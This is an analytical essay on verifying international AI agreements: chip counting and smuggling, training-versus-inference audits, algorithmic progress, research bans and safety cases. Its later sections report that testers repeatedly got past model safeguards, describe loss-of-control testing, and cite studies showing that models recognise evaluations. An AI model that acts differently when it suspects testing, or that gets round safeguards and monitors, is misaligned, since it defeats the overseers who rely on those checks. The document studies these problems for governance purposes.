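The list of signed treaties leaves out negotiations that failed for this kind of reason. Starting in 1978, American and Soviet officials discussed a ban on weapons that destroy satellites. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian craft, and American officials worried about Soviet weapons hidden on satellites. Inspections might have resolved these concerns, but American officials thought they would reveal too much about other American space systems, and the two sides never reached an agreement.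 A study of only completed treaties would include SALT, which limited missiles that satellites could count, but would omit these talks, which concerned a technology more like AI.

The record also omits some cases of restraint, because a government that quietly decides not to build a weapon needs no treaty and leaves little evidence of its decision. Still, past agreements offer only partial precedents for either kind of AI regime: inspections at missile factories, limits on weapons that satellites could count, and civilian industries that survived under supervision. How well these measures would work for AI depends on whether inspectors can find the chips and determine what they are being used for without learning other sensitive information.

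## Finding AI chips and checking what they are used for

New AI chips are easier to count than existing ones because they come from very few factories. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at its plants and a few others could therefore record each chip before it left. Some of those other plants are in China. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. A count based only on American and Taiwanese records would miss much of China's computing power.

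### Locating the chips that already exist

To find chips already in use, inspectors would probably start with sales records. Epoch AI uses vendors' financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage to estimate how many chips each large company owns. Governments could demand the vendors' order books, which would be far more precise. But a record of who bought a chip may not show where it is, because the buyer may keep it in another country or resell it. Epoch's map of large data centres, which relies on public data, covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also relied on public data, captured 10 to 20 percent of supercomputer capacity.

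Electricity use can reveal the largest sites. By January 2026, the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and drew over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is roughly 700 watts per H100-equivalent, and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore use about 130 megawatts, enough for some 100,000 American homes. A site with 16 would use about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out on any electricity grid.

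Satellite images can be used to check what companies say about their sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study of one data centre in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, found that company announcements did not match the construction visible from above. Analysts at Epoch estimate a site's power use from its visible cooling equipment. TechSpot reports that these estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, and that some data centres are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them.

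On-site inspectors can do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also report its own rough location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. This would spare companies the visits but require new or modified hardware that resists tampering. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips, according to the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026).

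Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect and several small ones might be used together for a single training run.

Intelligence agencies can find some of what inspectors miss. American officials believed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had filled a data centre in Inner Mongolia with banned Nvidia chips, but they did not know how it had obtained them, according to Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026). American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Such work finds particular sites and shipments but does not produce a complete count, and other countries can rarely check an accusation based on secret sources.

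### Smuggled chips

American export controls have tested how well a government can track chips after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

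Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results are reasonably close, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling.

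Other estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk built on that work and estimated 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

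These estimates mainly show that sellers' records can be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips, and that outsiders then struggle to say how many are missing. The number an agreement would miss could be lower or higher. The restricted chips are legal to sell inside China, so the authorities there have had little reason to help. Some of the smuggled chips are probably in large data centres, which inspectors could visit once both governments agreed. But a government that wanted to hide chips would have far greater means than a smuggling ring.

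### Why the number of missing chips matters more than their share

Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that this estimate relies on most of the chips being in data centres the size of small cities. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

The 98.5 percent appears to come from the cautious end of the team's range. A supplement to their scenario, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes competent American enforcement and a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. Under those assumptions, the team estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their central estimate is about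 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. Team members had different intuitions about secret projects and say they remain very uncertain.

Even a small share of the world's AI chips can be a very large number. When the world had 15 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 percent was 225,000. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with sixfold growth in 2023. If the total grows at the same 2.5-fold rate, it will pass 200 million around the start of 2029, roughly as the Plan A scenario assumes, and 1.5 percent will be more than 3 million. At that rate, each year that governments wait before counting chips more than doubles the number they can expect to miss, whichever kind of regime they choose.

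How much harm those chips could do depends on how much computation they can perform. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. Suppose that a training run achieves 40 percent of this, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The time a run takes is then

training FLOP / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

Sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. They need about 18 days for a run of 10²² FLOP and about five years for one of 10²⁴. With more chips, the times fall quickly:

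| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 1.5 million | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 19 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, because setting up a run takes time and large groups of chips work less efficiently. At full speed, sixteen chips would need about a week and two years.

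The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows at most 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Someone with 16 chips would have to run them for years to exceed the training limit. But a government with 1.5 million hidden chips could exceed it in an afternoon, even if it had declared 99 percent of its hardware. Better algorithms would let the same hidden chips produce a more capable model.

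The share of missing chips affects whether a secret project could keep up with legal ones. One of the scenario's authors points out that under Plan A, a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would fall far behind a world with 200 million, about half of them used for AI research. Under a shutdown, legal projects would not be advancing, and the same author accepts that a secret project with 100,000 chips might then give a country a real strategic advantage.

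This is a reason to let supervised projects continue, but it applies mainly to the danger that a rival gets ahead. A secret project that lost control of its AI could do great damage even if it were behind everyone else. The supervised projects might be able to use better AI to contain it, if their own systems were trustworthy.

### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what they are used for. If an agreement lets people keep running existing models, the basic task is to tell training from inference, which is running a trained model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange large sets of corrections to the model's internal numbers. In inference, a small group of chips can hold the whole model and answer a user's question, and only text has to enter or leave the group.

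Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by restricting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which can carry text but not the corrections needed for training. Inspectors would check the equipment without seeing anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. They are less confident in measuring power consumption alone, at least against a government trying to deceive inspectors.

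Restricted connections would stop many such groups from training one large model together, but each group could still train models on its own. At the speed assumed above, 128 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over two days and 10²⁴ in about seven and a half months. Inspectors would still need some record of what each group was doing.

Training and inference are also harder to tell apart than they used to be. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt many problems, then training it on the successful attempts. Much of the computation in this process is inference. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial training of models but accept that future agreements may have to cover later training and inference too.

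### Telling permitted training from forbidden training

A regime that permits some training needs to know which model a company trained, on what data and with how much compute. Companies and governments regard most of this as secret. One proposed solution works like a financial audit. The data centre's operator registers each job it runs, and auditors repeat random parts of those jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match and the registered jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were available, the chips had too little time left for a forbidden run.

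*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, describes six approaches that states could combine:

| Approach | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of the work they do | Both sides must trust the chips and their makers |
| Devices on network cables | The devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
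| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and other sensors help show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysts need trusted computers, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
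| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Other states cannot easily check it |

The researchers designed the approaches to be largely independent, so that someone who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. They found a plausible answer to each practical problem they identified, but concluded that states could probably get around the three technical approaches until engineers had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are much closer to being ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

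The paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. A regime with limits as low as MIRI's would therefore need to monitor much smaller activities than the paper covers.

MIRI has since worked on a more specific design for countries that trust each other very little. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes adding monitoring devices to existing data centres. The devices copy the traffic between servers and turn each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The data centre's owner keeps the full records and the other country receives only the hashes.

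Later, the other country picks some hashes at random, and the owner must enter the matching records into a sealed on-site computer system. The system checks that each record fits its hash, repeats the computation and releases only the kind of answer both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether an approved model did the work. Guards, cameras and inspections protect the equipment. Neither country has to trust chips the other made, because each can check results on its own hardware.

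Random checks can be effective even if auditors look at only a few records. Suppose that one recorded computation in a thousand breaks the rules. Auditors who examine n of them at random will pick at least one violation with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one violation is 63 percent with 1,000 checks and 95 percent with 3,000. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of computations a day, so a country that tried to cheat for months would very likely be caught. However, the calculation assumes that the records are complete and that an auditor can recognise a violation. It also doesn't cover chips in places without monitors.

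Screening on that scale also produces false alarms. If one check in a million failed because of a faulty component, inspectors would see failures almost every day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every failure as cheating, but that a government could cheat with little risk if it could blame every failure on faulty components. The draft calls for a procedure that requires more disclosure at each step until both sides know the cause, but it doesn't specify the details.

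### What exists and what remains to be built

Inspectors, cameras, satellites and intelligence agencies are available now. Some AI chips already have security features that can help prove which program they are running, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Engineers have begun testing individual parts of a monitoring system, such as a method for wiping computer memory, but Cankaya's complete system is still a design. The targets are to install it within weeks or months for less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that these targets are achievable.

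*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that nobody could reliably check compliance with rules for computation in data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Countries would need to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

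The Oxford researchers reached this conclusion under deliberately difficult assumptions: developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms would improve quickly, and the rules would apply to secret military and intelligence work. They were much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, where even five years would allow only limited verification. This leaves a serious gap in any agreement meant to slow military AI, though developers would still need data centres to train the most capable models for those weapons.

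Other estimates are shorter. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years. Scher and Thiergart thought that in less than two years engineers could design and test one device that attaches to existing chips, but that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. Once a device works, both governments must still inspect it, manufacture it in quantity and install it in each other's data centres.

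The agreement among these reports is encouraging, but a small group of specialists wrote them. Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford report and the RAND working paper, and MIRI's Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report and wrote the 2024 study with Thiergart. The systems have not been tested against a hostile government. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States sponsor test sites, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre, and use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

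Five years from now would be the end of 2031, three years after Kokotajlo expects AI to automate its own research. Even the two-year estimate leaves almost no room for delay. If his AI forecast is right, governments would probably have to start any agreement using the tools they already have.

### How much checking each regime would need

Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry would need the least information about what people do with AI, so inspectors would not need to examine companies' models, data or customers. Hidden chips would gradually wear out, and no factories would be left to make replacements. But inspectors would still have to search thoroughly, because a small hidden stock of chips would matter more than under Plan A.

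A freeze that left the chips running would also need continuous monitoring of their use. Checking would be easiest if people could only run approved models, perhaps with restricted connections between chips. It would be harder if the rules also limited what people could do with an approved model. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. A freeze that tried to prevent existing AI from speeding up AI research would have to detect this kind of violation, so it would need some of the same technology as a permissive regime.

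Supervised growth would require all of this, as well as inspections of new chips, new data centres and new training methods. At Plan A's American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents, an accounting error of one in 10,000 would equal 500,000 H100s. But growth would also make some checks easier. Companies could build monitors into new data centres from the start, which Rodriguez and Cox estimate would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of each centre's price. If inspectors controlled the chip factories well, hidden chips from before the agreement would make up a shrinking share of the total.

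Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that the public would hardly notice Plan A's controls on chip factories, their customers and data centres. It compares them with American rules for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies also have to register and be inspected. Its guess is that the controls would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the industry from about average to among the most tightly regulated in the country.

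People could ketheir phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all such devices in the world, and no government could organise that many in secret. If production of these devices nearly doubled, governments might have to cap it or require designs that cannot train AI.

The comparison with medicines is fair for the amount of paperwork involved, but less helpful for judging whether the controls would work. Drug inspectors answer to the same government that writes the rules, and the system can tolerate a few missing pills. Chip inspectors would have to convince a rival power that nothing important was missing. Plan A would also eventually let the United States and China remotely halt each other's chips, whereas pharmacies don't have to give foreign governments that kind of control.

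Plan A begins with a temporary halt to training, which would give engineers time to install the better monitoring before training resumed. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on chip counts, cameras, restricted connections and informants, as they would under a permanent freeze. If the new monitoring took longer than expected, governments would have to extend the halt or let training resume before they could check it properly.

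## Better algorithms and limits on research

Even if inspectors could account for every chip, a cap on compute would not hold AI at its present level. Researchers keep finding better training methods and preparing better data, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. This trend is called algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement assuming that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14 months.

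At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP will match today's run of 10²⁴ once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. The number of years, t, follows from

3ᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2

After about four years, anyone could train, without permission, a model as capable as the best one MIRI's draft would allow today. The draft lets people keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Those chips would need about five years to train such a model now, but with better algorithms they would need only 18 days by then.

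The agreement's council could cut its limits by two-thirds every year, but the number of chips that people could keep unmonitored would have to fall just as fast, from 16 to one in about two and a half years. After that, monitoring would have to extend to household computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### How fast the requirement is falling

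Threefold a year may be too low. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate also covers refinements made after a model's initial training, which the 2024 study left out.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher number. For each level of capability, Aaron Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell. He then averaged the results, giving more weight to those he trusted more. But such comparisons can rest on very few models. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. That pair would imply that the compute needed falls more than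 200-million-fold a year.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, also makes progress look faster. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If a halt left existing models in use, developers could still distill them. That would spread existing capabilities to smaller developers, but distillation alone would probably not produce a model much better than the best existing one.

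Other evidence suggests that a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress. The 2024 study implied that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations on small models. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

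On this account, much of what looked like a stream of discoveries was a few discoveries that yielded larger gains as training runs grew, and a cap would prevent that growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute needed for a given level of performance would have halved about every 13 months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held constant.

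| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²² FLOP to match today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Forethought, runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 7.2 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The slower estimates don't settle how quickly methods would improve under MIRI's draft, whose ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of that size. Nobody has measured the rate of improvement when the largest runs stay at 10²⁴ FLOP for years.

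### Sudden advances and longer thinking

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance on top of the usual trend would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. A jump that large would nearly close the gap between MIRI's two thresholds. The council would have time to adjust its limits if the compute needed fell steadily, but it might get almost no warning of a jump.

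More inference can also make up for less training, for instance when a model reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gains a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training. None of the existing training thresholds the paper reviews imposes obligations on inference.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains from extra inference compute level off until researchers find better ways to use it. A model like GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that dangerous amounts of inference may also require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. A better training method is harder to contain, because anyone who learns it can use it on whatever chips they have.

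### Banning the research

MIRI would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, and would let monitored training runs use only approved methods. To enforce these rules, inspectors would need to know whom to watch. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that this group could number in the thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or in the tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and chip company employee. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

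Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Inspectors could interview researchers about their recent work, and governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US securities regulator already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI tools could search a company's code for forbidden work and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets.

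Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run. A secret team might develop a better method on a few chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to exploit the method. If an unfamiliar method appeared in a monitored data centre, inspectors would know that someone had done forbidden research. This check would not catch a team that had enough hidden chips.

A ban would also discourage people from looking for better algorithms. Investors would withdraw, and many researchers would change subject rather than risk prison. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting the compute requirement a hundredfold would take 42 to 420 years instead of 4.2. But Scher calls his guess speculative, and a country's laws would not deter its own government from running a secret project.

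Secret data centres are the hardest problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models and found that researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100 chips or fewer. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. At present a secret project would also need rare experts, and other governments might notice if those experts disappeared from public life. Once AI can do the research, the project would need only chips and a capable model.

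Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of this research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to check what people were asking AI systems to do, in addition to interviewing them. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers, but a small model on a home computer is much harder to find than a person. A research ban therefore becomes less reliable the longer governments wait to impose one.

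### The objections to a ban

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". A government that can question scientists, search their computers and review their papers could use those powers against political opponents or legitimate research. One precedent is American law, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. But AI researchers work in universities and companies all over the world and often share their code publicly, so a ban on AI research would intrude on many more people.

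The boundary between forbidden and permitted research is also unclear. MIRI wants to exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but a technique invented for one might improve general AI as well. A dataset meant to make a chatbot more pleasant could also make it more intelligent, and a new way to supervise AI might help developers train a more powerful system. Scher deliberately leaves open which research to forbid. One rule he suggests would limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data, so that the model is less able to do AI research. Inspectors could measure the share of code, but the limit would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

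### Publishing the research

Plan A would instead make research public and regulate which methods companies use at scale. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would train models and run experiments in special data centres under American and Chinese supervision. Anyone could buy computing time there and test the newest models. Regulators could still ban a dangerous method in these centres after it became public.

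The models would stay inside. The plan limits outgoing data to about a megabyte a second, partly to prevent model theft. But Barnett notes that the best open models are about a terabyte, so one could be copied out at that speed in 12 days. The limit would therefore work only if someone noticed the theft in time. To make that easier, the plan publishes a copy of everything that leaves.

The AI Futures Project chose openness partly because it doubts that secrecy would work. It compares three arrangements that permit new training, with what it calls very rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak:

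| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a secure site but can go home, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | 14% |

If these estimates are about right, ordinary secrecy would protect only another fifth of the progress but would hide most of the evidence that outside experts need. Keeping researchers on site would protect much more, but few scientists would accept that. The project team says it has no security experts and would like some to make their own estimates.

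Experience at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, shows how secrecy hampers outside scrutiny. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher describes trying to assess the risk that companies lose control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not even ask how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small team could discuss them, and new considerations emerged once others could join. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors.

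Openness has drawbacks too. Companies might avoid embarrassing safety tests if they had to publish the results, and secret projects would receive a steady supply of new methods. The AI Futures Project accepts the risk of helping secret projects because it fears bad regulation more. That is reasonable while secret projects are far behind, but openness becomes much riskier if a single published idea could let one of them catch up.

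The value of openness also depends on the regime, because the public needs information to judge new AI systems. Plan A would allow a succession of them, while a strict halt would allow few. A research ban would therefore do less harm to public understanding under a halt, but it would still keep scientists from learning things that might help make AI safe.

Forethought raises a different problem for Plan A, which would slow algorithmic progress while increasing the largest training runs from about 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. If the best methods work better at larger scale, bigger runs will make those methods easier to discover, and regulators will find it harder to slow algorithmic progress. For example, even a badly built transformer would outperform an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

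### Restricting only the chips

Another response is to limit compute and let researchers continue, as Plan A* would. This avoids interrogating scientists or deciding which ideas to forbid. It would also work better than MIRI assumes if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale.

The 36 innovations Barnett studied are evidence against relying on a compute cap. Researchers developed the transformer, for example, on a single machine with eight chips that are now obsolete. Yet he counted only the experiments in each original paper, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that an idea held up at scale. The compute used to develop new innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would require about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would obstruct more research than it would have in the past. But researchers with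 fewer chips would look for ideas that needed less compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes from its own experiments that hardware limits can slow progress but cannot fully prevent it.

### Whether a halt could leave research free

If governments adopted MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but placed no limits on research, better algorithms would let permitted training runs match and then surpass today's largest, which use about a hundred times as much compute as the cap allows. Matching them would take 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, and two years if it improved tenfold. The halt would then have become a permissive regime in which nobody was responsible for deciding which new methods were safe.

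AI progress might still be slower under the halt than under Plan A. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for nine years, a run at the cap would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, far below the 10³² that Plan A would allow in 2035. At tenfold a year, it would be equivalent to 10³³, more than Plan A's largest run before counting any improvement in Plan A's own methods. The two would be equal at about eightfold a year, which is well within the range of current estimates. The cap would probably slow research somewhat, which favours the halt. But Plan A, unlike the halt, would give regulators a chance to examine each advance.

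A halt of a year or two would therefore probably not need a research ban, unless someone made a sudden breakthrough. Barnett, however, thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some limits on research. A halt meant to last for decades would need either an effective ban or far fewer chips than MIRI's draft leaves in place. Krueger's plan would reduce the number of chips that far, and a better algorithm is much less dangerous when hardly anyone has the hardware to run it at scale.

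## Deciding which AI development is safe enough to allow

A regime that allows development to continue lets regulators examine each new system, but it also requires them to decide whether the system is safe. Governments can postpone that decision under a halt.

The proposals differ on who decides, but a joint review would go roughly as follows. A developer describes the system it wants to build, what it expects the system to be capable of and how it will control it. American and Chinese reviewers study the evidence, run their own tests and ask for more information. They then approve the project, refuse it or set conditions, such as keeping the finished model inside a guarded data centre.

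Reviewers would have to approve each system more than once, because they cannot test it before it is trained. Until then, they would have to rely on predictions and tests of smaller models. After training, they could examine the system itself, but by then the company would have it and someone could steal it. They would have to decide again whenever the developer retrained the model or connected it to new tools, while also reviewing other companies' systems.

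### How a safety case works

Developers would probably present their evidence as a safety case. The method began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies.

A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here is an invented example:

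- **Claim:** People who use the model through the company's website cannot get substantial help with making a biological weapon.
- **Argument:** The model refuses such requests, and a separate filter blocks dangerous answers if it does not. An attacker would have to defeat both.
- **Evidence:** Specialists spent several weeks trying to get past both defences and failed.

A reviewer can challenge each part. The specialists may have had less time or skill than a real attacker, or a single trick might defeat both defences at once. The claim also covers only the website, not the risk that someone steals the model and removes its safeguards.

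Some published examples leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument, reviewers cannot see what the developer is assuming, and the assumptions are often the weakest part.

A developer can argue that a weak system is unable to do serious harm. For a system capable of serious harm, the developer has to show either that safeguards would stop it or that it would not try. Plan A relies largely on safeguards until AI reaches the level of top human experts. But the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

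Feakins and colleagues think AI developers rely too much on tests of the finished product. Engineers do test how aircraft engines cope with bird strikes, but they trust an engine mainly because of the decisions they made while designing it. A proper safety case would also start when development does and continue for as long as anyone used the system. Otherwise it could become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

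This is good advice, but AI developers can follow only part of it. They can record which data they used and why they chose a training method. Unlike aircraft designers, they cannot work out from a model's design how it will behave, so they have to learn most of what they know about it by testing.

### Why misuse is easier to test than loss of control

Testers can imitate a criminal quite closely by typing the same requests and trying the same tricks. If the model gives them dangerous instructions, the safeguards have failed. Reviewers can therefore set a standard for resisting misuse and check whether a model meets it.

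Safeguards have improved under this kind of testing. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AISI's testers took several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried.

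Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes more recent test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It collects attacks through competitions and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates are 1.4 and 5.7 percent.

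These rates are low, but attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 of them at the 2.9 percent rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Companies can make repeated attempts harder by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. Misuse is still far from solved, but reviewers can measure how well the safeguards work and ask for better ones.

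Testing whether a system would escape human control is much harder. Nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to take over a company's computers and wait to see what it does. The behaviour might also be so rare that testers would be unlikely to come across it. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, reviewers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about

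3 / n

Showing that an AI system does something catastrophic in fewer than one task in a million would require about three million tests without a single failure. Even then, the result would apply to ordinary use only if the system behaved there as it did in the tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Many models can detect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked them which were tests. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

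Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked. A model might have this ability and never use it, but models sometimes mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

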